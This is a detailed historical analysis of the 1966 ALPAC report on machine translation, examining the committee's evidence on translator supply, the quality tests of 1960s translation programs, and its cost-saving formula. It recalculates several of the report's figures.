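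The other two members, David Hays of the Rand Corporation and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had worked on machine translation. Oettinger's group had found raw machine output far more expensive than human translation. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that both men had become disillusioned and were no longer active in the field when the committee met, so no member had a current project to defend. Hays also specialised in computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language, which the committee later recommended for support.

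Seventeen people testified at four meetings between June 1964 and March 1965. Five represented human translation, including the director of the Joint Publications Research Service. Seven came from organisations that worked on machine translation. They included Gilbert King, who had moved from IBM to the Itek Corporation, and Paul Garvin, who had left Georgetown for the Bunker-Ramo Corporation. None of the listed witnesses was then at Oak Ridge, the Foreign Technology Division or the Georgetown project. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project by 1967, complained about this to a reporter for *Science* (Nelson, 1967). He thought the committee should have looked harder at the places that were using machine translation.

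### Two reasons to pay for research

The committee decided that the agencies could justify paying for research on scientific grounds, if the field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or on practical grounds, if the work had "a clear promise" of soon cutting costs, substantially improving performance or meeting an operational need. According to the National Academy of Sciences preface, the committee thought the agencies had mostly been paying for practical reasons, so it studied "the whole translation problem".

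This choice did much to decide the outcome. Yngve's attempt to make a machine understand a text might be excellent science, but he could not promise early savings from it. And if the agencies could already get all the translations they needed, even a fairly good machine would be hard to justify. *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing* (Pierce, 1965), a draft for the members, began with the state of machine translation and then turned to the need for it. The published report reverses that order, with eighteen pages on human translation before six on machines.

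Hutchins writes that the committee rejected the scientific argument for machine translation. The rejection applied only to machine translation as a practical goal, since the committee later used the same argument to support computational linguistics.

### Was there a shortage?

The strongest evidence against a shortage of translators came from the Joint Publications Research Service. It had about 4,000 translators under contract, used about 300 of them in an average month and could double its output immediately. Most of the translators had other jobs and translated at home, so those not in use were not all waiting for work, but doubling the output required only about 300 more a month. Only about 35 per cent of the pages the service produced in fiscal 1964 were scientific or technical.

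The evidence about job-seekers was weaker. The US Employment Service in Washington had 523 translators registered and no current request for a full-time one. Titus (1967), in *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation*, objected that some of the 523 were freelances who could not take full-time jobs, some were immigrants on visitors' visas, and others were bilingual people whom nobody had tested on technical documents. The office had searched hard for translators that year, and its list had since shrunk to a couple of dozen. Titus also reported that government research administrators thought skilled technical translators were, if anything, in short supply. They said the Air Force had advertised across the country for two translators and found none.

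These officials were defending their own programmes, and two unfilled jobs do not prove a shortage. But the committee's appendix does not resolve Titus's objection about the 523, because it lists how many of them could translate Swahili, Bengali or Tagalog but not how many could translate Russian.

Forty-five information offices, most of them in government, had told a congressional committee that a lack of translators limited their work. ALPAC asked them again and received 25 replies. Nine clearly confirmed the problem, and seven of these blamed a lack of authorised posts. Only one blamed a lack of qualified people. ALPAC reasonably concluded that the problem lay in the agencies' budgets and that research on machines would not solve it.

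The committee also thought translation too small a business to justify much research. It estimated that the government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, including $5.3 million for its own staff and $3.6 million for commercial agencies. It was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily on mechanising "a small and already economically depressed industry" with fewer than 5,000 workers. But a machine that halved the government's bill would have saved $6.5 million a year, enough to repay a decade of research in about three years. The industry's small size was therefore a good reason to stop funding research only if no such machine was likely soon.

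### Learning Russian and translating less

The committee suggested that people who used many Russian translations might do better to learn the language. It cited studies in which scientists learned to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. Pierce's draft lists 72 hours of tuition in one study, 45 to 60 in another, and 45 to 200 in a British investigation. The government's ten-week course took 300 hours, though it included some conversation. The committee acknowledged that government staff had hardly used such courses. The advice made most sense for an analyst who read Russian every day, and anyone who also needed Chinese would have to learn that language too.

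English-speaking scientists also needed translations less than their colleagues abroad. In a survey of 3,000 entries in *Physics Abstracts*, 76 per cent of the papers were in English and 14 per cent in Russian.

The committee was more worried about too much translation than too little. In a 1962 study, American medical and biological journals had their referees judge translated Soviet articles. The referees found 31 per cent of 36 physiology articles acceptable, 23 per cent of 41 in biophysics and 76 per cent of 25 on cancer. The committee took the low figures as a sign that many translations were not worth making. But it gave no acceptance rates for American articles for comparison, and an agency that follows Soviet science may need to read work that an American journal would reject.

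Some evidence went against the committee's case. The government was also paying for translations in Israel, Poland and Yugoslavia with local currency from the sale of surplus American crops, and demand for these was five times the supply. The committee set this aside because the translations were free, and it considered demand for almost anything free to be "insatiable".

The committee took complaints about delay more seriously. A Defense Department research organisation wrote that it could not get special requests translated quickly, and chemists complained more about delay than about quality. Raw machine output met this kind of need on a small scale at Oak Ridge, where François Kertesz told Nelson that 16 to 20 scientists had used it regularly over two years. The committee agreed that speed was a crucial problem but looked for improvements in editing and production. It concluded that translation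 faced no emergency, and that the task was not to meet a "nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation".

### The verdict on machine translation

The committee defined machine translation as turning machine-readable text into useful text in another language, with no human translation or editing. By this definition, it wrote, "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text", and there was no immediate prospect of any. The Air Force's service did not qualify because it used post-editors. King told the committee that his company planned a translation service with post-editing. Garvin and J. C. R. Licklider of IBM said they would not advise their companies to start such a service.

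The raw output at Oak Ridge and Ispra counted as machine translation only if it was "useful". The committee printed samples from four systems, including Ispra's, all translated from the same Russian article on space biology. In the Ispra version, guinea pigs became "the maritime piglets" and many words stayed in Russian. The Air Force's program turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The committee described such output as mostly decipherable but sometimes misleading, called it "slow and painful reading", and supported this judgement with experiments.

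The samples are certainly bad. Hutchins points out that two of the four systems were still experimental, which the committee did not mention, but the other two were in daily use and their output was also poor. The committee did not find out whether scientists at Oak Ridge and Ispra could use such text, though it could have asked them.

Pierce's draft was a little kinder to the pioneers than the published report. It included a sentence, later cut, in which he disagreed with an unnamed commentator who had called them "charlatans and crooks". In both versions, the committee admitted that nobody could rule out a sudden success, but thought one very unlikely. It wanted researchers to continue "in the name of science", and added that it might have felt differently if there had been a pressing need. Its verdict therefore depended on its argument that there was no such need.

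### Where the $20 million went

The committee's best-known figure is the $20 million that the government had spent on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. The sponsors supplied the amounts and decided for themselves which spending to count.

| Source of the money | Years | Amount | Recipients listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 1956–1965 | $9,613,000 | None |
| National Science Foundation | 1954–1965 | $6,585,227 | Many, led by the University of Pennsylvania ($1,362,200), Harvard ($1,054,960) and MIT ($911,700) |
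| Army | 1958–1965 | $1,322,000 | None |
| CIA | 1958–1963 | $1,314,869 | Georgetown |
| Navy | 1953–1965 | $971,600 | None |
| **Total** | | **$19,806,696** | |

It is uncertain exactly what the table covers. Pierce's draft had put the total at $15 million. Macdonald told Nelson that the foundation's $106,600 for Georgetown had really come from the CIA, which would change who paid but not the total.

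Hutchins argues that $12 to 13 million is a better estimate of American spending on machine translation research. He subtracts about $1.5 million for three conferences, ALPAC itself, the grants to Masterman's unit in England, and the University of Pennsylvania's money, which paid for linguistic research that people at the time did not regard as machine translation. Most of his reduction, another $6.4 million, depends on evidence from elsewhere that perhaps two-thirds of the Air Force's money went to computer equipment. This leaves about $12 million.

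His figure is fairer for judging what linguists and programmers achieved with their grants. But some of the equipment was presumably for the Air Force's translator, so its cost belongs in the total for the whole attempt. Hutchins agrees that the return was poor even for the smaller sum.

The committee observed that the $20 million was more than the government spent on translation in a year. This compares ten years of research with one year of translation. Per year, the research cost about $2 million and translation $13 million.

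### Glossaries from a computer

The committee was much more hopeful about machine-aided translation, in which a computer helps a human translator. It described two European services that used computers to look up technical terms.

The West German armed forces used a computer in Mannheim to make glossaries for translators. A translator underlined the difficult English words in a text, and an operator punched them on cards in their dictionary forms. The computer then printed the words with their German equivalents, in the order they appeared in the text. It could produce three or four glossaries in about ten minutes.

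The agency had tested the idea on four translators, none of them a specialist in the subject. Two translated the same English text, one with ordinary reference books and access to experts, the other with only a glossary. They then swapped methods for a second text, and the other pair did the same with two more texts. Without the glossary, the work took 50 to 86 per cent longer, with an average of 66 per cent. Translators with the glossary also made a third fewer errors.

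Translation took an average of 66 per cent longer without the glossary, so the glossary saved 40 per cent of the time. The committee assumed a saving of about 50 per cent when it estimated the cost of such a service. Even 40 per cent was probably optimistic, because the glossaries in the trial contained every technical term in the text. In a test run of the computer system in February 1965, the trial dictionary had no entry for "missile-launcher". For "weather beacon", in a sentence about the uses of a destroyer, the computer gave a word for a weather buoy. The agency warned translators not to accept the computer's suggestions blindly.

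The other service belonged to the European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg, which had four official languages. Its head of terminology, J. A. Bachrach, estimated that translators spent at least a quarter of their time on problems with terms, and up to three-quarters on difficult documents. An operator typed in the whole sentence containing an underlined word. The computer searched its stored sentences for those with the most words in common and printed them, so that the translator could see how the term was used. Each query added to the collection, which made a good match more likely later. The committee gave no trial results for this system. Hutchins calls the system the forerunner of Eurodicautom, a later European term bank.

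Both services avoided the problem that had stopped Bar-Hillel and Yngve, because a person still chose the meaning. The committee thought machine-aided translation mostly needed "good engineering".

### The recommendations and Pierce's plea

The committee recommended spending on computational linguistics and on better translation. It wanted experts to judge the linguistics as science, whether or not it helped translators. For translation it listed nine practical subjects, including ways to measure quality, causes of delay, the cost of different machine aids, and whether anyone read the finished translations. It also proposed turning the dictionaries built for machine translation research into reference works for human translators. It named no sum for this work, but wanted the agencies to spend money "hardheadedly" on short-range goals.

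Reviewers at the Academy feared that the agencies would read the report as a reason to stop supporting computational linguistics too, and asked Pierce for a separate statement. He estimated that serious work would cost $600,000 to $700,000 a year at each centre, and thought four or five centres were justified. He asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year, mainly from the National Science Foundation. He argued for large centres on the grounds that small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". Titus noted that each centre would receive 50 per cent more than any machine translation project, and doubted that there were enough computational linguists to staff them.

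Pierce's figure was higher than the ten-year average of $2 million for machine translation and related work. By the committee's table, it was also higher than the roughly $1.5 million spent in fiscal 1965, but lower than the roughly $4.1 million spent in 1964. Most of the 1964 money came from the armed forces. The foundation's grants that year were about $1.7 million, their highest level, so Pierce's figure would have required it to spend at least $800,000 more. He was asking the government to change the purpose of the research and move most of the cost to a civilian agency, not to save money.

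### Whose needs?

Hutchins faults the committee for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies, and almost only translation from Russian. But that was its commission, since three agencies had asked how to spend their research money, and they were not responsible for the needs of European industry.

This reply justifies the committee's focus on government agencies better than its focus on Russian. The committee's instructions covered the translation of foreign languages in general, and the Air Force was also interested in Chinese and German. The committee considered Chinese only to report that the Joint Publications Research Service could handle two and a half times the existing demand.

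The committee's remit also limits what anyone can conclude from its findings. The committee wrote that scientists in other countries needed translations more than American scientists did. The European Coal and Steel Community had to translate between four languages and had enough work to justify building a computer system, and a surplus of translators in Washington did not help its staff.

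## ALPAC's tests of translation quality

The committee called raw machine output "slow and painful reading". As evidence, it printed samples from four systems, obtained two counts of post-editors' corrections and cited a reading test that the Air Force had paid for. It also ran three trials of its own, because it believed that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality.

### Four samples and the sentences of 1954

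The samples in the National Academy of Sciences report all came from one Russian article on space biology, so readers can compare the systems phrase by phrase. Words in capitals are Russian words the program did not translate.

| System | "Orbital flights below the earth's radiation belts" | "Serotonin in the blood" |
|---|---|---|
| Bunker-Ramo | orbital flights of lower/below than radiation belts/regions/flanges of earth/land/soil | serotonin in the blood |
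| Computer Concepts | orbital flights below of the radiational belts of earth | SEROTONINA in KROL |
| Air Force | orbital flights lower than radiation belts of earth | gray-fineness in blood |
| Ispra | orbital flights of below radiation belts of ground | SEROTONINA in blood |

The Bunker-Ramo program printed several translations of a word and left the choice to the reader. In one place it gave "is/eat", because the same Russian form can mean either. The Air Force program apparently did not have "serotonin" in its dictionary and split the word into pieces meaning "grey" and "fine".

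Below the samples, the committee printed some sentences from the 1954 demonstration, such as "They prepare ammonite", and remarked that these were more readable than the later output. Hutchins suggests that this comparison was perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method. Garvin had fitted the 1954 sentences and rules to each other, whereas the later systems had to translate an article that nobody had prepared them for. Two of the four later systems were also still prototypes, one of them Garvin's own Bunker-Ramo system.

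The committee mentioned that the 1954 text was "simple, or selected", and it called such early results "deceptively encouraging". The comparison was a fair warning about demonstrations, but it was not evidence that machine translation had become worse in ten years. Testing that would have required running the old and new programs on the same text, and the 1954 program's 250 dictionary entries would have included hardly any of the words in a text about space biology.

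### What the post-editors corrected

IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, counted the corrections that post-editors made to four machine-translated articles. They made 1,252 corrections in about 5,700 words, or about 22 per 100 words. The rate varied from about 14 in one article to more than 30 in another. Words with several meanings accounted for 37 per cent of the corrections and word order for only 7 per cent. Most of the rest were "miscellaneous insertions and corrections".

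Arthur D. Little made a more detailed count at the Foreign Technology Division, with 7,573 corrections to about 200 pages:

| Problem | Share of corrections |
|---|---|
| Missing word | 35% (19% were articles, such as "the") |
| Wrong word | 26% |
| Wrong word order | 13% |
| Two translations printed, editor had to choose | 12% |
| Word left in Russian | 4% |
| Other | 11% |

In about three out of ten cases where the program printed two translations, both were wrong. Bar-Hillel had proposed using an editor who knew no Russian, but such an editor could not have corrected these cases by choosing between the two translations.

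The counts are a good guide to what the editors spent their effort on, but they don't reliably show how much the errors would have troubled a reader, because a missing "the" counts as much as a mistake that reverses the meaning of a sentence.

### Carroll's two scales

The committee's main experiment was an attempt to measure translation quality directly. Miller and Beebe-Center (1956) had argued in *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations* that the proper measure of a translation is how exactly it preserves the meaning of the original. This was hard to apply because there was no accepted definition of meaning. Carroll (1966) found a way to avoid the problem in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*.

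Carroll decided that a translation needs two qualities, intelligibility and fidelity. A sentence can have one without the other, since a perfectly clear translation may contradict the original. To make the intelligibility scale, he sorted about 200 translated sentences into nine piles, so that the steps between piles seemed equal, and then wrote a description of each pile. A sentence that scores 9 reads like ordinary text. At 5, readers get the general idea "only after considerable study", but are then fairly confident that they understand it. At 1, the sentence seems impossible to understand, however long readers study it.

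To measure fidelity, he had raters read a translated sentence, then read the original and judge how much it added to, or changed, what they had understood from the translation. They gave a score of 1 if the original added nothing and 9 if it completely changed or reversed the meaning, so a high score means a bad translation. They gave a 0 if the translator had put in information that the original lacked.

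With this method, raters only had to notice how far their own understanding changed, without deciding exactly what a sentence meant or how much of its meaning had survived. The method also let people who knew no Russian judge fidelity, because Carroll could show them a reliable English translation in place of the original. He had planned to use a published translation, but it turned out to contain questionable passages, so two Harvard specialists in Slavic languages made a new one.

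### Six translations of one book

The test material came from *Machine and Thought*, a Russian book on cybernetics published in 1960. Carroll had six complete translations of it. One was the published version, which was supposed to be careful, and two were quick ones that translators had dictated. The other three came from computer programs that he identified only as A, B and C. He chose 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all, after excluding any with formulas or tables.

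Eighteen of the raters were Harvard science students who knew no Russian, and 18 were expert readers of Russian. Each person rated all 144 sentences but saw only one of the six versions of each, so that a good translation could not help them understand a bad one. Three people from each group therefore rated each version of a sentence. The sentences appeared in random order and without context. The raters knew that machines had translated some of them, but not which.

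These were the average intelligibility scores from the students without Russian:

| Translation | Intelligibility (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Published human translation | 8.30 |
| First dictated human translation | 8.21 |
| Second dictated human translation | 7.36 |
| Program B | 5.72 |
| Program A | 5.50 |
| Program C, an early attempt | 4.73 |

Both groups of raters judged all three human translations significantly better than all three machine translations in both fidelity and intelligibility. The first dictated translation was about as good as the published one. The expert readers of Russian gave slightly higher scores for intelligibility, presumably because they could guess the Russian behind a strange phrase, but they agreed with one another less than the students did.

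Scores for individual sentences varied a lot around these averages, and some of the machine's sentences scored higher than some of the human ones. One sentence in the new reference translation reads "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton." The table gives the six versions of this sentence without their first word, "However", and the average results from three students for each.

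| Translation | Version | Intelligibility | How much the original added | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | each machine is far from being called an automaton | 8.33 | 5.67 | 4.3 |
| First dictated | it is not every machine that is referred to as an automatic machine | 8.67 | 1.33 | 4.3 |
| Second dictated | far from each machine is called an automatic machine | 7.33 | 2.00 | 4.7 |
| Program B | far not each machine is called an automatic device | 7.00 | 2.33 | 4.7 |
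| Program A | by far not every machine is called automatic machine | 7.00 | 2.00 | 7.0 |
| Program C | it far/far not each machine is called by the automatic/slot mach. machine | 2.67 | 7.33 | 26.7 |

The published translation is clear but wrong. It suggests that no machine deserves to be called an automaton, while the original means only that some do not. Programs A and B produced clumsier English that was closer to the Russian.

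Such cases were rare enough that the two scales agreed almost perfectly when Carroll averaged the scores over all the sentences. He suggested that measuring intelligibility might be enough for practical purposes, but advised keeping the second scale as a safeguard. The safeguard was important because bad English and wrong meanings usually went together in these programs' translations, but would not in every program's. A program that always printed a single smooth translation, as Bar-Hillel had feared, could score well for intelligibility and still mislead its readers.

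The raters also timed themselves with stopwatches. They took about twice as long on the machine-translated sentences as on the human-translated ones, but this included the time spent choosing a score as well as reading. For another sentence, which asked what degree of automation makes a mechanism an automaton, the students averaged 6 to 8 seconds on the human versions and 11 to 25 seconds on the machine versions.

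The experiment left little doubt that these three programs translated this book much worse than people did. It is less certain how far the result applies to other texts and programs. The passages dealt with subjects such as logic, the origin of cybernetics and the kinds of human behaviour that a machine cannot reproduce, so they were not typical of the journal articles that government agencies wanted. Because Carroll did not name the programs, readers cannot tell whether they included either of the systems in daily use. Hutchins presumes that they were the systems in the printed samples, but those samples came from four systems. The raters also read single sentences in random order, whereas a scientist reads a whole article and can use one sentence to understand the next.

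The scales lasted longer than the systems. In a 1979 review for the European Commission, Van Slype considered rating on a scale the most effective way to measure intelligibility and fidelity. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes US government tests of a similar pair of qualities, fluency and adequacy.

### Whole articles, read by graduate students

A study at the American Institutes for Research in Washington tested translations in a way closer to how scientists use them. ALPAC cited a preliminary report of June 1965. *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents* (Orr and Small, 1967) contains the full results.

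Orr and Small took 37 complete journal articles in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering, about 20,000 words in each field. They used three versions of each article: the Air Force's raw machine output, its post-edited translation, and a human translation, usually from an American professional society, which an expert had checked against the Russian. The readers were 384 advanced graduate students in the three fields, at about thirty universities. Each student read a third of the articles in each version and answered multiple-choice questions with the text available throughout. A bell or buzzer sounded every ten minutes, and the students marked how far they had got.

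The table compares the machine-translated versions with the human translations.

| Field | Version | Fewer correct answers | More time | Fewer correct answers per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Post-edited | 3.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Physics | Raw | 9.5% | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| Earth sciences | Post-edited | 4.7% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| Earth sciences | Raw | 15.7% | 26.4% | 32.3% |
| Electrical engineering | Post-edited | 3.7% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
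| Electrical engineering | Raw | 17.1% | 14.9% | 27.0% |

ALPAC reported that readers of the raw output in physics were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and had a "comprehension level" 29 per cent lower. For post-edited text, its figures were 3, 11 and 13 per cent. The physics students answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly with raw output and 84 per cent with human translations. The 21 per cent agrees with the 27.3 per cent in the table, because someone who takes 27.3 per cent longer works 21 per cent more slowly. "Comprehension level" was the number of correct answers per ten minutes, so it combined the losses in accuracy and speed and was not an additional loss.

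In earth sciences, ALPAC reported a loss in comprehension level of 25 per cent for raw output and 23 per cent for post-edited text, which made post-editing look almost useless. The published losses are 32 and 15 per cent, so post-editing removed about half of the loss. ALPAC's own accuracy and speed figures for this field also imply losses close to the published ones.

The wording of some questions may have put the machine translations at a disadvantage. Orr and Small wrote the questions from the human translations and sometimes reused words from those translations. One question asked about crystals "perpendicular to the substrate", but the raw output had "sublayer" and the post-edited version had "backing". This was probably not the main reason for the difference, because the raw output also did worse on questions that paraphrased the text or required an inference. Typing mistakes in the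 Russian input also counted against the machine translations. In electrical engineering, Orr and Small found 432 misspellings that the program had printed untranslated.

The percentages make the raw output look better than it was because they include answers students could have guessed. Each question had four possible answers, so a student who guessed every time would have got about a quarter right. If only correct answers above that level count, raw output reduced accuracy by about 14 per cent in physics and 28 per cent in electrical engineering.

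Orr and Small thought the raw output "surprisingly good". They suggested that readers might get used to it with practice, which could make expensive post-editing unnecessary. They also noted that it reduced readers' speed more than their accuracy. Pfafflin had found the same with IBM's translations from a Russian engineering journal in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments* (1965). ALPAC used the preliminary results as evidence against machine translation. The two judgments differed mainly in their standards, because the same results show both that raw output was worse than human translation and that specialists could still learn a great deal from it.

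In this test, the students took at most 27 per cent longer with raw output, whereas Carroll's raters took about twice as long. The students read whole articles, which gave them context that the raters lacked. The students also spent part of the time thinking about the questions, which may have made the difference in reading speed look smaller. Neither experiment timed people who were simply reading an article for information.

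### Translating and post-editing compared

In another trial, 23 people translated a 1,135-word passage from *Machine and Thought* and post-edited a machine translation of a second passage of 765 words. Eleven worked under contract for the Joint Publications Research Service, six were government translators, three came from commercial agencies and three taught Russian. Ten of them had done post-editing before.

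They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. Twelve people were faster at post-editing and eleven at translating. Eight found post-editing harder than translation, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one gave an answer between "easier" and "the same". Many complained of contorted sentences and too many alternative words, though some found the machine helpful with technical terms. Only one seldom had to look at the Russian, which counts against Bar-Hillel's early hope that a post-editor would not need to know the source language.

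The committee drew attention to the difference between fast and slow translators. It reported that the four fastest lost 34 per cent of their output when they post-edited, and the four slowest gained 37 per cent. It calculated the second percentage by dividing the gain by the post-editing speed. Together the four slowest translated 21.4 words a minute and post-edited 34.0, so the usual method, dividing by the translation speed, gives a gain of 59 per cent. The slowest translator was slightly slower at post-editing than at translating.

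Part of this pattern would have appeared even if post-editing made no difference. Some of the fastest people on the first passage probably found it unusually easy and would have tended to do less well on any second passage. When people are grouped by post-editing speed instead, the four fastest worked at almost the same speed on both tasks, 11.5 words a minute when translating and 11.8 when post-editing, while the four slowest fell from 6.1 to 5.3. But the fastest translators slowed down a great deal, and most of the people who found post-editing harder were among the faster half, so the committee was probably right that post-editing wastes a good translator's skill.

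In the main part of its report, the committee wrote that post-editing in the trial "took as long as translation". It also quoted at length a physicist who had found post-editing a waste of time. Hutchins objects that the results were inconclusive and that the committee emphasised the negative side. The committee also wrote that post-editing was faster than translation at the Foreign Technology Division. This fits the trial, in which slow translators gained most from post-editing. The division's own translators averaged only about 240 words an hour, or four a minute, which was slower than anyone in the trial. They may not really have been slow translators, though, since an office average probably includes more interruptions than a timed exercise.

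The 23 people translated one passage and post-edited another, so a difference in the passages' difficulty could have hidden a real difference in speed. The committee also reported no comparison of the finished texts' quality, so it is unknown whether the people who saved time did so by leaving more mistakes.

### The editors' ranking

The last trial did concern finished translations. Six science editors and the owner of a translation agency ranked ten documents by how well they read. Five came from the Joint Publications Research Service and five from the Foreign Technology Division. Four of the division's documents were post-edited machine translations, and the fifth was a rough, unedited human draft.

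The service's translations took the first three places, and one of the post-edited machine translations came fourth, close behind. The rough human draft came last. In the main part of its report, the committee called the service's translations "superior" and wondered why the Air Force paid more for its own.

The evidence for this was weak. Each of the ten documents translated a different text, on subjects from brucellosis to shock waves, so the editors may have preferred some of them because the original authors wrote better. The editors were told to judge only how the English read, and a translation that reads well can still be unfaithful. Carroll also calculated that the difference between the two groups of five was not statistically significant.

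## ALPAC's calculation of cost

After testing the quality of machine translation, ALPAC thought that only a "compelling economic argument" could justify giving readers raw output. It looked for one in the National Academy of Sciences' *Cost Estimates of Various Types of Translation*, an appendix to the ALPAC report. The appendix compares the costs of eight ways of providing translations to an imaginary agency. Most of the prices came from Arthur D. Little's study of the Foreign Technology Division. The committee presented its estimates "with diffidence" because it lacked some of the data.

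### Fifty analysts and 11 million words

The imaginary agency has 50 analysts who follow Soviet publications. Each reads 1,000 words of Russian material a day on 220 days a year, which makes a total of 11 million words. Each analyst earns $12,000 a year. With a third added for leave, pensions and similar costs, the 50 analysts cost $800,000 a year. The agency needs no translations if its analysts know Russian. Otherwise, it has to choose between the other methods in this table.

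| Method | Price per 1,000 Russian words | Cost per year | Committee's view of the quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's own translators | $40.09 | $440,000 | Good |
| The same, dictating to typists | – | Slightly less | Good |
| Post-edited machine translation | $36.18 | $400,000 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $31.47 | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Machine-aided translation | $28.60 | $310,000 | Excellent |
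| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | $240,000 | Fair |
| Raw output | $7.63 | $80,000 or more | Unsatisfactory |
| Analysts who read Russian | $0 | $0 | – |

The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words. The committee estimated that 1,000 Russian words become 1,350 English ones, so it multiplied $16 by 1.35 to get a cost of $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words.

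The estimate for machine-aided translation is one of the weakest. The committee halved the cost of the translators' time and added nothing for the computer. If it had instead used the 40 per cent saving from the German glossary trial, the total would have been about $340,000, close to the contractors' price.

The committee may have been too cautious about dictation. It assumed that translators who dictated would produce 25 per cent more, so the agency could replace 25 translators with 20 translators and eight typists, each paid half as much as a translator, saving only one translator's pay. But one Washington agency had doubled its translators' output through dictation on texts with few illustrations. If the imaginary agency did the same, its bill would fall to about $355,000.

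The committee preferred to employ analysts who knew Russian, and assumed that they would cost no more than other analysts and read no more slowly. Training all 50 for ten weeks would cost about $180,000 in pay, less than one year's bill from the Joint Publications Research Service. Slow reading could be a bigger problem. The service's price for 1,000 Russian words would pay for a little over two hours of an analyst's time, so an analyst who needed two hours longer to read 1,000 words in Russian than in English would save the agency almost nothing.

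### The saving formula

Raw output was cheap to produce but slow to read, and the loss of time grew with every reader. The committee expressed this in a formula:

S = CH − CM − WN(TM − TH)

| Term | Meaning | Committee's value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Saving from using raw output, per 1,000 Russian words | To be calculated |
| CH | Cost of human translation, per 1,000 Russian words | $21.60 |
| CM | Cost of raw output, per 1,000 Russian words | $7.63 |
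| W | Cost of a reader's time, per hour | $10.00 |
| N | Number of readers | Varies |
| TM | Hours to read 1,000 words of raw output | 0.16 |
| TH | Hours to read 1,000 words of human translation | 0.08 |

The first part, CH − CM, is the saving in production: $21.60 − $7.63 = $13.97. The rest is the cost of slow reading. Each reader spends an extra 0.08 hours, or about five minutes, on 1,000 words, and this time costs $10.00 × 0.08 = $0.80. The formula therefore becomes:

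S = $13.97 − $0.80 × N

Raw output saves $13.17 with one reader and $0.37 with 17, but loses $0.43 with 18. The break-even point is 13.97 ÷ 0.80, or about 17.5 readers, which Hutchins rounds to 20 in his summary.

The appendix contains several arithmetic errors. For 80 readers the formula gives a loss of $50.03, but the printed figure is $40.13. The printed losses for 175 and 615 readers are too high by $1.00 and $0.10. None of these errors turns a saving into a loss. A mistake in the hourly cost matters slightly more. The committee divided $12,000 by 220 days and got $60 a day, but the correct figure is $54.55. This reduces W to $9.09 and raises the break-even point to about 19 readers.

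### Other reading times

The most doubtful values are the reading times. Arthur D. Little had found that people read good English at 200 words a minute. The committee halved this speed for raw output based on Carroll's experiment with single sentences, although the analysts would be reading whole documents.

The committee also had evidence from Orr and Small's test with complete articles. If the committee's "21 percent slower" for physics meant 21 per cent more time, the break-even point would rise to about 83 readers. The full results gave 27.3 per cent, which would put it at 64.

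The committee also knew of the experiment by Pfafflin, who worked at Pierce's company, Bell Telephone Laboratories. Her engineers read short passages and then answered questions about them. They took an average of 3.7 minutes for a human translation and 4.6 minutes for a lightly corrected machine translation. The difference shrank with practice, from 1.4 minutes on the first passage of each kind to 0.3 minutes on the fourth.

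A different mistake made raw output look better than it was. The committee's prices are for 1,000 Russian words, but its reading times are for 1,000 English words. The analysts would have to read 1,350 English words for every 1,000 Russian words, so TM and TH should both be 35 per cent higher.

The committee did not calculate any of these alternatives. The table applies its formula to them, changing only the values named in each row.

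| Change to the committee's values | Break-even number of readers |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5 |
| Readers have 1,350 English words to read | 13 |
| Raw output takes 27.3% longer (Orr and Small, physics) | 64 |
| Raw output takes 14.9% longer (Orr and Small, electrical engineering) | 117 |
| Raw output takes 24% longer (Pfafflin, average) | 72 |
| Raw output takes 27.3% longer, and readers have 1,350 English words to read | 47 |

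The fairest of these estimates is probably 47 readers, because it combines times for complete articles with the correct number of words, but it ignores mistakes. At the rate they gave correct answers, the physics students who read raw output would have needed 41 per cent more time than readers of human translations to reach the same number of correct answers. Using that figure instead of 27.3 per cent lowers the estimate to about 32 readers. The lower estimate still counts a misunderstanding as a few lost minutes, although an analyst who acts on a wrong translation could do the agency far more harm.

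The price of raw output was also too low because it left out overheads and the cost of the equipment, while the Joint Publications Research Service's price included overheads. If overheads and equipment had doubled the cost of raw output, the committee's break-even point would have fallen from 17.5 readers to about eight.

However, the formula does not account for speed, which was probably the main reason scientists at Oak Ridge accepted raw output. It leaves out, for example, the wait for a translation from the Joint Publications Research Service, which promised 50 pages in 15 days.

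The committee also doubted that its comparison was fair. It thought raw machine output should be compared with a rough human translation, dictated and left uncorrected. In one experiment, conference interpreters dictated a translation of United Nations minutes in 9.7 hours. State Department translators took 37.6 hours to translate and review the same text, and their version was hardly better. Scientific articles full of formulas would have been harder to dictate. The committee did not know what rough dictated translations would cost, so it used the Joint Publications Research Service's price.

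### 175 copies and 175 readers

Whether raw output saves money, given a threshold of 17 or 47 readers, depends on how many people read a typical translation. One agency told the committee that about 90 per cent of the documents it had translated came from openly published sources. It made 175 copies of each of those translations, but only one copy of each classified document. The committee applied these proportions to the 11 million words and assumed that each copy had one reader, who read all of it.

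On this basis, using raw output for everything would waste $1,257,597 a year, which is the printed loss of $127.03 per 1,000 words for 175 readers, multiplied across 9.9 million words. Using the Joint Publications Research Service for everything would waste only $14,487, because raw output saves $13.17 per 1,000 words on the other 1.1 million words, which have a single reader.

The larger figure cannot apply to the imaginary agency, because it exceeds the $800,000 total cost of the agency's 50 analysts. If 175 people each read 9.9 million words a year, the agency would need nearly 7,900 analysts, each working at 1,000 words a day.

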